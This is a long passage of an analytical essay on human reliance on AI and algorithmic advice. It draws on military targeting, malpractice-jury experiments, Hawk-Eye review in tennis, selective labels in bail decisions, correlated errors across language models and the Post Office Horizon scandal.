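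The paper calls the last row "algorithm aversion" and concludes that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. But it counts people as following the advice only if they switched to it. The 44 and 45 percent therefore seem to include everyone who had already given the correct answer and had no reason to switch. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so most of their supposed rejections probably came from cadets who were already right. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

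The cadets' resistance to wrong advice is better evidence, but its cause is uncertain. The public got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. However, they tested the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and fewer than half of the cadets they invited took part. They suggest that West Point's training helped but say they can't prove it.

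Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in testing, whether the adviser was an AI or a person. The public barely distinguished between the two levels of testing. Cadets were also less likely than the public to believe that AI is more accurate than people.

Advice had a much stronger effect when people could not check it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had more than 500 people play drone operators. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember which mark it had carried and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion before they made their final decision.

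The robot's opinions were random, but participants didn't know this. When it disagreed with them, they usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. They could not look at the mark again, whereas people in the easier aircraft rounds could compare the plane with a guide. Someone unsure of her memory might sensibly defer to a machine that seems to have a better one. The experiment therefore shows how easily unreliable advice can do harm when people have no evidence of its record, though trained drone crews might respond differently.

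### Targeting software in recent wars

Armies now use software to gather intelligence and suggest targets on a much larger scale. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, about 20 people in an American army corps used a program called the Maven Smart System to match the performance of a targeting unit that had more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that American forces were relying on AI to speed up their operations against Iran. Neither the staffing figures nor the reported speed shows how often the targets were wrong. A smaller staff has fewer people who might notice a mistake, but a staff of 2,000 could also miss it if they all depended on the same faulty intelligence.

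The most serious allegations concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and the *Guardian* published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that a system called Lavender had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected militants, and that the military used it knowing that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it.

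These are claims by anonymous participants, not the findings of an official inquiry. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target was legitimate.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they argue that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence Israeli commanders required before an attack. If that is right, more time for analysts would not have solved the whole problem, because an analyst could check every target carefully and still approve many strikes on civilians under the low threshold her commanders had set for calling someone a militant.

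## Does a machine relieve the pressure on the decision-maker or add to it?

An analyst who approves a target from a list still answers to a commander, just as a doctor answers to her patients and an elected judge to the voters. Software could ease that pressure by letting them blame a mistake partly on its advice. It could also increase the pressure, because other people can later compare the recorded advice with the decision. The effect on errors depends partly on who makes that comparison: a jury after a patient is harmed, a colleague or employer, or a crowd that watches the machine reverse a decision.

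### Jurors and the missed warning

In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues published an experiment on how jurors judge a radiologist who missed something that an AI had caught. More than 1,300 adults read two invented malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. In one, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed a chest abnormality, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

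The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the cases. One version didn't mention AI. In the others, an AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. The following results are from the brain bleed case.

| What the participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | about 56% |
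| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist missed the bleed in every version, but the AI's disagreement hurt the radiologist much more than its agreement helped. The share of people who sided with the patient rose by almost 20 percentage points when the AI had found the bleed, and fell by about 6 when the AI had missed it too.

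The error rate in the third row is the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Knowing this rate may have suggested to participants that some bleeds are hard for anyone to find. Bernstein says that people who know an AI isn't perfect also have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it, and that many people otherwise think of AI as "magic".

Jurors need to know the AI's error rate because a trial shows them an unusual case. On the figures given earlier, Google's breast-screening AI would flag about 9 women with cancer and 56 healthy women in every 1,000. A radiologist who dismissed one of those flags at random would be right about six times out of seven. But patients sue when the AI was right and the radiologist dismissed its flag, so jurors don't see the more common cases in which the dismissal was correct.

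### The incentive to agree

Radiologists who know how jurors react have a reason to go along with an AI's warning even when they doubt it. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He adds that the radiologist's caution then leads to anxiety and further tests for patients.

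Like a judge's fear of headlines, a radiologist's fear of legal trouble lowers the decision threshold, but only for patients whom the AI has flagged. Suppose that a missed bleed does 9 units of harm to a patient and a needless follow-up scan does 1, so a scan is worthwhile when the chance of a bleed is above 10 percent. If missing a flagged bleed also does the radiologist 10 units of harm through legal trouble, her threshold for flagged patients drops to 5 percent (0.05 × 19 = 0.95 × 1). She will order scans for flagged patients whose chance of a bleed she puts at 7 percent, although the scans do them more harm than good on average.

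When the AI gives the all-clear, fear of blame could make a radiologist less careful. She is blamed slightly less for a miss if the AI missed it too, so she might want more evidence before ordering a scan that the AI did not call for. Fear of blame could therefore add false positives when the AI flags a problem and false negatives when it doesn't. The experiment measured laypeople's verdicts rather than radiologists' behaviour, so it can't show how large either effect is in a hospital.

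The way a radiologist works can make the verdict less harsh. In a follow-up, the researchers gave 282 participants a similar case. An AI correctly flagged a brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Some participants read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, with the AI's result already available, and others that she had examined it first without the AI and then again with it.

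*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7 percent) sided with the patient when the radiologist did a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9 percent) when the radiologist did two. Penn State describes jurors in the first group as "almost 50% more likely" to find against the radiologist, but by these counts they were 41 percent more likely.

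The 53 percent is close to the 56 percent who sided with the patient in the earlier experiment when no AI was used. A first reading without the AI may therefore remove most of the penalty for contradicting it, but the follow-up had no group without AI to confirm this. The researchers also changed two things at once, the number of readings and whether the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result, and jurors may care about only one of them.

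Forming an opinion first also makes people less likely to copy someone else's mistake, so a habit that looks better in court may improve diagnoses too. However, it takes longer, and a radiologist who rereads the scan only for the record will impress jurors but won't find anything missed the first time.

### Doctors who follow unusual advice

Because malpractice law favours standard care, legal scholars had worried that doctors would reject good advice from an AI whenever it recommended something unusual.

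*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this with 2,000 American adults, who read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

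In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint, whereas American courts leave the decision to lay jurors. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

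| Who rated the doctor | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

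A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose departs from both the AI and normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of following the AI. In 2020, following its advice raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points. Participants rated a doctor who gave five times the standard dose on the AI's advice slightly higher than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose (5.09 against 4.55).

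Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the pattern among Americans held up three years later. But the AI's agreement then made a difference of only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier figure. Americans may have become less impressed by AI, or the drop may have arisen because the two studies recruited participants through different survey companies. Among German physicians, the AI's agreement mattered mainly for a doctor who gave the high dose, and made no statistically significant difference for one who gave the standard dose.

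None of the groups in the later study clearly preferred a doctor who refused the AI's unusual advice to one who followed it. Fear of a lawsuit therefore need not stop a doctor from following unusual advice that is good, but it also gives her little reason to refuse unusual advice that is bad.

As in the radiology experiments, the participants knew the outcome. Tobia and colleagues point out that the AI's advice was right for the patient whenever the doctor rejected it. They also note that even doctors who settle out of court, as most do, have reason to care about such ratings, because a settlement depends on what both sides expect a jury to decide.

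### The moral crumple zone

Following a machine gives a person only limited protection when the machine is wrong. In the radiology experiment, half of the participants still found against a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had also missed.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argued that people can be blamed for the failures of a system they barely controlled. She based the idea on well-known accidents involving automated systems and on how the media covered them. The term compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the whole system fails, the operator takes the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology. This can happen by accident or by design, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography.

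*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes an Uber test car that struck and killed a woman in 2018. The automated driving system had failed to recognise her, but much of the blame fell on the human driver whose job was to watch the road and take over. The paper also cites Elish's analysis of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had not malfunctioned by the standards of its certification, so the pilots were the only part of the system left to blame.

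Operators in a moral crumple zone may still be at fault. A driver who looks away from the road is at fault even if no one could watch an automated car attentively for hours. The claim is that she gets more than her share of the blame, which is hard to prove without agreement on what that share is. Experiments can at least test whether people blame someone more when her partner is a machine rather than another person.

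*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that when a team's decision turned out badly, participants held a person more responsible if she had worked with an AI than if she had worked with another human. The paper suggests that people see someone who works with an AI as having more freedom to decide for herself. By contrast, a trainee who obeys a senior doctor can say that the doctor gave the order.

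Studies of cars that share control with a driver have produced conflicting results about blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes one by Awad and colleagues in which people blamed the automated driver less when both it and the human had made mistakes, and another by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more. The paper compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can assign some of it to an AI and when they can't. It uses "blame leakage" to mean fault that shifts from the AI to someone else when jurors can't assign it to the AI. A jury without that option might therefore blame a doctor for an AI's mistake, even if it thinks the AI was the main cause.

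Kentucky's judges may have been better protected from blame than a radiologist is, because the recommendations they received came from the legislature, while she can point only to software whose output she had a duty to check. If so, a hospital that tells its doctors to "use the AI but rely on your own judgment" leaves them open to blame both for following a wrong recommendation and for overriding a right one.

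### What colleagues think of people who rely on AI

Jurors punish doctors for ignoring an AI, but other clinicians may think less of them for using one. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine, an American hospital system, to rate a doctor who had prescribed a new drug to a patient with diabetes. In different versions, the doctor used no generative AI, used it to verify her decision, or used it as her main decision-making tool.

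| Average rating of the doctor | No AI | AI to verify | AI as main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Healthcare experience she provides (1 to 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

Using AI only for verification roughly halved the loss in perceived competence. The same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for making accurate assessments (4.30 on a scale of 1 to 7), and rated a version customised for their institution higher (4.96). They seem to have thought a good doctor could benefit from the tool but shouldn't need it.

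That need not be prejudice, since a doctor who lets a chatbot choose a drug for a common disease may well be less skilled than one who can choose it unaided. The survey is also weak evidence about clinicians in general, because the researchers invited about 4,000 people in a single hospital system in 2024 and only 276 finished it. People with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond.

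Such opinions affect patients only if doctors change their decisions to protect their reputations. Yang and colleagues did not test this, but Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested for the same behavior in 450 freelancers he hired to sort images into categories. They answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. A human resources specialist would evaluate them, and 30 percent would get a second job at double the pay.

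The evaluator saw how many of each worker's final answers were right and, for some workers, also how often they had changed an answer to match the AI's. Those workers changed their answers in 26.2 percent of cases, compared with 30.5 percent for the others, and their accuracy was 76.4 percent instead of 79.1. On these figures, they lost about six correct answers for every ten recommendations they refused because the evaluator could see their changes.

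The workers whose reliance was visible did not make up for this in other ways. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but got no more of them right. In signal detection terms, they demanded more evidence before trusting the AI but became no better at telling its good advice from its bad.

They behaved this way even though Almog had told them that the evaluator would consider only their expected accuracy with the AI's help. Telling some of them that the evaluator also knew about their strong work records made no difference. Workers could choose a trait for their employer to praise in public feedback. More than twice as many chose confidence in their own judgment when the feedback would also reveal how much they had used the AI than when it would not.

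The workers were right to fear that accepting AI recommendations would count against them. Almog later asked returning workers to evaluate one another and paid them according to the accuracy of the person they were paired with. They marked people down slightly more for accepting three additional AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

People also cared how their use of AI looked to others when no money depended on it. In Almog (2025), *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, 220 online participants did a similar task and then joined a video call of a minute or two to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half knew that the caller would also compare their use of the AI with the average. The caller's opinion could not affect their earnings, but this group used the AI's advice 4.5 percentage points less often than the other half, and their accuracy was 2.7 points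 lower.

Doctors have more at stake than freelancers who sort pictures, which could strengthen or weaken the effect. Almog expects people to worry more about colleagues they will meet again than about a stranger on a call. But a doctor who might save a patient by taking the advice has a better reason to ignore what her colleagues think.

### Correction on centre court

A machine that checks people's decisions afterwards creates a different kind of pressure, because it can expose their mistakes in public. Tennis introduced such reviews in 2006. Officials call each ball "in" or "out", and a player who disagrees can request a review by Hawk-Eye, which uses cameras to reconstruct where the ball landed. A screen shows the result to the whole stadium.

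*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares 109 men's tennis matches without Hawk-Eye review and 589 with it. At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed before players were allowed to challenge calls, so the researchers could identify officials' mistakes with and without review, including those nobody challenged.

Without review, officials wrongly called "in" about 25 percent of balls that landed up to 20 millimetres outside the line, and this rate was 8.6 percentage points higher with review. The rate of mistaken "out" calls on balls that landed up to 20 millimetres inside the line was 4.1 points lower with review. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is significant when the researchers compare balls just outside the line with those up to 40 millimetres inside (p = 0.034).

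Officials have a reason to prefer wrongly calling a ball "in" to wrongly calling it "out". If an official calls a ball "in" during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the correction settles who won the point. If she calls it "out" and it was in, her call has already stopped the rally. The chair umpire must then decide whether the player could have returned the ball, and either award the point or order a replay. Nobody can know how the rally would have ended, so the players can dispute that decision in front of the crowd.

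Officials' behaviour within matches fits this explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, officials tended to avoid the same mistake on later close balls. Each additional reversal of an "out" call shifted their later calls by 8.9 percentage points more than a reversal of an "in" call did.

However, the officials may also have learned from their corrections. Without review, they called "in" only about 43 percent of balls within 20 millimetres of the line, perhaps because people tend to misjudge where a fast ball bounces. With review, they called 49 percent "in". An official who discovered that she called too many balls "out" would call more "in", and so would one who dreaded a dispute.

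Tournaments also did not adopt review at random. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments they observed both with and without review, the difference between the two sides of the line fell from 14.5 to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

### How review changed the errors that remained

Some people worry that workers become careless when they expect a machine to catch their mistakes. Lee and colleagues report in their study of baseball that an earlier version of the tennis study found officials made fewer errors overall with review. The November 2026 version no longer finds a significant change. For balls within 100 millimetres of the line, the estimated error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, with a standard error of 0.8. This gives little support to the idea that review makes officials either more accurate or more careless.

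Officials made fewer mistakes on average when their calls could be reviewed, but on serves that landed within 20 millimetres of the line, their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32 percent. Serves are the fastest shots, so officials may gain little from trying harder to see them.

The raw figures below show how the officials' reaction and Hawk-Eye's corrections combined. They do not adjust for differences between the matches.

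| Errors per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line | Mistaken "in" | Mistaken "out" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' errors without review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Officials' errors with review | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Errors left after Hawk-Eye's corrections | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

Players' challenges corrected only about a third of the mistaken "in" calls and a fifth of the mistaken "out" calls. If officials had made the same mistakes as before review, those correction rates would have left 3.7 mistaken "in" calls and 6.5 mistaken "out" calls, or 10.2 in total. The actual total was lower, but it included more than 3.7 mistaken "in" calls.

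Whether the officials' reaction made review more valuable therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If mistaken "in" and "out" calls are equally harmful, review was worth about a third more than the forecast. If a mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, review was worth less than the forecast, even though fewer errors remained. A hospital or court estimating the value of a checking program would face the same problem if it assumed that its staff would keep making the same mistakes.

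### Baseball's 2026 challenges

Reversing a call is usually simpler in baseball's challenge system than in tennis. The batter has not swung, so the ruling mostly changes a ball to a strike or a strike to a ball, and there is no interrupted rally to judge. Players challenged 8,447 calls in the 1,974 games up to 24 August, and the system overturned 4,525 of them, or 53.6 percent.

Umpires were not necessarily wrong half the time, because players challenged about four calls a game, out of well over a hundred, and chose ones they thought were wrong. Players also left many wrong calls unchallenged, perhaps because they didn't notice the mistake or were saving the challenge for a more important moment.

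After an overturned call, umpires briefly changed how they judged pitches near the same edge of the strike zone, but the change didn't consistently last into the next game. Over the season, their boundary between balls and strikes moved closer to the machine's. Changes in how consistently they called pitches near that boundary mostly continued an earlier trend.

The boundary may have shifted because umpires faced the threat of correction, but the league also changed its definition of the strike zone in 2026, so umpires may have been following the new rule. Lee and colleagues placed all twelve seasons of data on a common scale to allow for the change, but this can't separate the effect of the new definition from that of the challenges.

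### From sport to hospitals and courts

In sport, researchers know the right answer for almost every decision, which is seldom true in medicine or justice. Hawk-Eye's average error is reportedly 3.6 millimetres, and an official rarely has information about where a ball landed that the cameras lack. Researchers can therefore tell an official's mistake from a reasonable disagreement. They can't do this when a judge detains someone, because they don't observe what that person would have done if released (the selective labels problem).

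The machine's accuracy also affects how people respond to being corrected. A tennis official can hardly dispute Hawk-Eye's ruling, but a doctor can reasonably reply that the program questioning her diagnosis is often wrong. A reversal may therefore embarrass her less and teach her less. Almog and colleagues expect their findings to apply best where the reviewing system is nearly always right when it intervenes.

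Corrections in hospitals and courts also tend to be slower and less public. A wrong call in tennis is corrected within moments in front of thousands of people, while a patient may learn of a missed tumour years later, and a letter about it may reach only the doctor and the hospital's lawyers. People who hate being corrected may also leave their job when such review is introduced. The tennis study could not observe this because the pool of officials stayed much the same.

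Studies of sport can show that experienced professionals may change their decisions because of what happens after a mistake, even when they don't see the machine's answer beforehand. Suppose a court introduced software that reviewed bail decisions. Reversing a needless detention would mean releasing the defendant, but it could not give him back a job he had already lost. Reversing a mistaken release would mean sending officers to find someone who might have fled. If judges reacted as the tennis officials seem to have done, they would favour whichever mistake was less awkward to correct, which might be the more harmful one. Studies of sport cannot show which mistake judges would favour.

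### When the pressures conflict

Being watched has made some people follow a machine more and others follow it less. The bail judges who faced an election followed more recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, while the workers in Almog's study followed the AI less. One likely reason is that their audiences saw different things. Voters may hear about a single release that went against official advice and ended badly, but they don't know how often a judge agrees with the software. The workers' evaluator saw how often they relied on the AI but not which recommendations they rejected.

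A radiologist can have both kinds of audience. Suppose her department publishes how often each doctor changes a reading to match the AI, and she knows that a lawyer could obtain the AI's output if a patient sued. She might reject some of its suggestions about minor findings to look independent, and accept its doubtful warnings about strokes and cancers to avoid a lawsuit. The first habit would add misses and the second would add false alarms. Her overall rate of agreement with the AI could stay the same, so a manager who tracked only that rate would see no change.

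## Which errors become harder to see, and which easier?

A hospital can easily record how often its doctors agree with their software, but it can't infer much from that rate about how often either is wrong. Finding an error requires knowing the right answer, and sometimes the decision determines whether anyone ever learns it.

### Errors missing from the record

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants, releases 70 and detains 30. Fourteen of those released miss a court date or commit a crime, and these false negatives go on record. Suppose also that 12 of the 30 detained would have done the same if released. The other 18 were detained needlessly, but nobody can identify them because all 30 were in jail, so the record shows only 14 of the judge's 32 errors.

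If she had detained ten more people, three of whom would have committed misconduct if released, her visible errors would have fallen from 14 to 11. Her hidden errors would have risen from 18 to 25, and her total from 32 to 36. Anyone who graded her by the record would think the stricter decisions were better, and a judge who detained everyone would have no recorded errors.

In other institutions, the error that is hard to see is a wrongly dismissed case. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes child abuse hotlines, where researchers observe outcomes only for the calls that screeners pass on for investigation. If a screener dismisses a report of real abuse, the mistake may go unnoticed unless someone calls again or the child is badly hurt. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) finds the same problem, known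 as selective labels, well beyond criminal justice, especially where an institution decides whom to let in or turn away.

Selective labels also distort what a machine learns. Developers want a program to estimate whether a defendant would commit misconduct if released. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a program trained on observed outcomes learns the risk only among people a human had already selected. In bail cases, those are the people a judge thought safe enough to release.

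Suppose 20 defendants have identical files. A judge releases the 10 whose relatives come to court and promise to look after them, and detains the rest. One of the 10 she releases commits misconduct, and 6 of the others would have if released. The true rate for people with this file is 7 in 20, or 35 percent, but the program estimates it at 10 percent because it is trained on the released defendants.

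Testing the program on similar past cases wouldn't expose the mistake, because the test data would have the same gap. The program would predict a misconduct rate of 10 percent, and about 10 percent of the released defendants in the test would have committed misconduct. The error would appear only when a court followed the program and released every defendant with the same kind of file.

*Man and machine* warns that assuming jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same file doesn't solve the problem if judges also act on information that isn't in the file. The assumption would be reasonable if the judge had detained half of the 20 defendants because she was in a bad mood, since the detained and released halves would then be alike. The better a judge's private information is, the larger the errors this assumption causes in a program that lacks that information.

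*COMBO and COMMA* (2025) compares a new statistical model with the VPRAI, a pretrial risk score, using only defendants whom the court had released. The paper acknowledges this limitation, but its results can't show how accurate either method would be for everyone arrested.

The bail studies described earlier partly avoided this problem by comparing judges who differed in leniency. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) proposed a simple version of this approach called *contraction*. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 70 of a similar 100. Researchers have a program choose 20 of the lenient judge's 90 to detain. They know how all 90 behaved, so they can count the misconduct among the remaining 70 and compare it with that of the strict judge's 70. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) reports that this method showed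 algorithms could outperform some judges, and that later researchers extended it to immigration detention.

Contraction can't test the program on the 10 people whom even the lenient judge jailed. *Man and machine* describes researchers who ran simulations for such defendants under several assumptions about the judges' private information. Another approach is to find cases that many experts consistently reject and assume they would have turned out badly. This supplies answers where no outcomes exist, but if all the experts share a prejudice, the program will learn it as fact.

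### What a log of agreement can hide

When a program gives advice, an institution can record each recommendation and each override. If the institution later learns the right answers, it can count how often the person was right and how often the program was right when they disagreed. A court can do this only for overrides that released someone, so a review that relied on recorded misconduct would find a judge's lenient mistakes and miss her harsh ones.

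Agreement is even harder to interpret. In an invented example, staff at each of two hospitals followed 970 of 1,000 recorded recommendations.

| | Good machine, careful reviewer | Poor machine, absent reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 970 | 970 |
| Machine's errors | 30 | 150 |
| Machine's errors corrected | 30 | 5 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 0 | 25 |
| Errors left | 0 | 170 |

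Two hospitals could both report that their reviewers agree with the machine in 97 percent of cases. The first has a good machine and a reviewer who catches every error. At the second, the reviewer glances at the screen and occasionally overrides a recommendation, usually wrongly. To tell the hospitals apart, someone would have to independently check a sample of the cases in which the reviewer and the machine agreed.

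More detailed logs can help an auditor judge whether reviewers are checking the machine's answers. A reviewer who approves each case in three seconds probably isn't checking much, although some cases are that easy. If the log includes the answer she gave before seeing the machine's, the auditor can see how often she changed her mind. Overrides might fall because the machine has improved or because the reviewer has stopped checking, so the auditor would also need to know whether the software had changed in the meantime.

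Cases that the program never flags may not appear in the log at all. Suppose a program flags 60 of 1,000 patient files, and staff agree with 54 of the flags. The log shows 90 percent agreement. If the program missed another 12 patients who needed attention, staff had no flags to override for them, and nothing in the log would prompt anyone to look for them.

Police in England and Wales may soon depend on AI to review and summarise evidence, as the government plans to change the law to allow this. Prosecutors must give the defence any material that might undermine the prosecution's case or help the accused, a duty called *disclosure*. The average fraud case contains over 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*.

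Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* gives the example of software that searches five million documents for evidence that someone knew of a fraud. It might find every message containing "fraud" or "scheme" but miss an ordinary-looking email that would clear the defendant. Investigators working by hand also miss such emails, often because they don't realise the emails matter. But an investigator can explain in court why she set a document aside. When software excludes one, the explanation may depend on a private company's trade secrets, and the defence can hardly challenge the omission of an email it doesn't know exists.

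### When everyone misses the same case

A second opinion can expose a silent error, but only if the second reader doesn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two readers each miss 10 percent of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same cancer 1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). More generally,

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

where *p* is each reader's miss rate and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the readers always miss the same cancers. The first term is the rate at which both would miss a cancer by chance, and the second is the excess that comes from making similar errors. With a correlation of 0.5, they both miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5 percent.

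| Correlation between misses | Cancers both readers miss | Cancers only one reader misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

The second reader catches 90 percent of the cancers that the first one missed if their misses are unrelated, but only 45 percent if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. That correlation also halves the number of cancers they disagree about, so they have fewer reasons to look again. A manager might mistake the growing agreement for greater accuracy.

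A program can make two readers individually more accurate and still cause them to miss more cancers as a pair. Suppose both start using the same program, which cuts each reader's misses from 10 to 5 percent of cancers but raises the correlation between their misses from 0 to 0.5. The share of cancers that both miss then rises from 1 to 2.6 percent.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved a similar result for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their mathematical model, firms compete for the same applicants, and each firm has a reason to adopt a shared algorithm if it ranks applicants more accurately than the firm's own recruiters. But once every firm uses the same ranking, no one makes a separate judgment that might correct its mistakes. The firms can then end up with worse hires on average than if they had all kept their less accurate recruiters. The result doesn't establish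 how often this happens.

Shared errors also change who is harmed. If three hospitals each miss 10 percent of cases of a disease and their errors are unrelated, a patient with the disease who visits all three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being missed every time. If all three rely entirely on the same program, her chance is 1 in 10. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani and colleagues called this pattern *outcome homogenization*. They measured it by comparing how often every system fails the same person with the rate expected if the systems' errors were independent. In their experiments, systems that shared training data reliably failed the same people more often. The effect of building systems on the same underlying AI model was less consistent.

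Language models from different companies may not offer independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on two public collections of test results, covering 349 and 71 models, and on 20 models that rated résumés. Models often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they had features in common. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22 percent of all questions. Such a close match suggests a direct relationship between the two models, although the companies had not publicly described one.

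More accurate models made more similar errors, possibly because they get the easy questions right and miss mainly those with a tempting wrong answer. Some of the "errors" could also be correct answers that the answer key wrongly marked as incorrect, which good models would share. If the pattern holds outside tests, a hospital that used the two best models to check each other might get less protection than it expected.

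*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent. If 15 models were each right 80 percent of the time and made unrelated errors, their majority would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

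A figure like 87 percent leaves out how often models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that reflects both how often models fail together and how often they give the same wrong answer when they do. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They are both wrong on 10, and on 8 of those they give the same wrong answer, so they agree on 80 percent of their shared failures. The paper instead divides the 8 by the 30 questions that at least one model got wrong, which gives 27 percent. A person who sees both models' answers can't tell those 8 mistakes from well-founded agreement, but the models visibly disagree on the other 22.

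### How Horizon's errors became convictions

In 1999, Britain's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who run local branches, used it to record their transactions. When a software fault made a branch's accounts come up short, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible for the shortfall. Many were accused of theft. Others were charged with false accounting, some because they had signed off accounts they couldn't balance.

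The Post Office brought many of these prosecutions itself and secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. The Post Office knew Horizon had bugs that subpostmasters couldn't see, but did not disclose them to the people it was prosecuting.

A change in the law had made Horizon's figures easier to use as evidence. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed a computer's output as evidence only if the party using it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault hadn't affected the output. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section, a change the Post Office had supported. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that since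 the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence otherwise. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

A subpostmaster would have struggled to meet that burden because she had only her own branch's figures. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant is unlikely to find evidence of a fault without access to the system. The barrister Paul Marshall has argued that the Law Commission relied on two false beliefs, that operators can usually see computer errors and that operators usually cause them. Horizon contradicted both beliefs because it had bugs that caused errors operators could not see.

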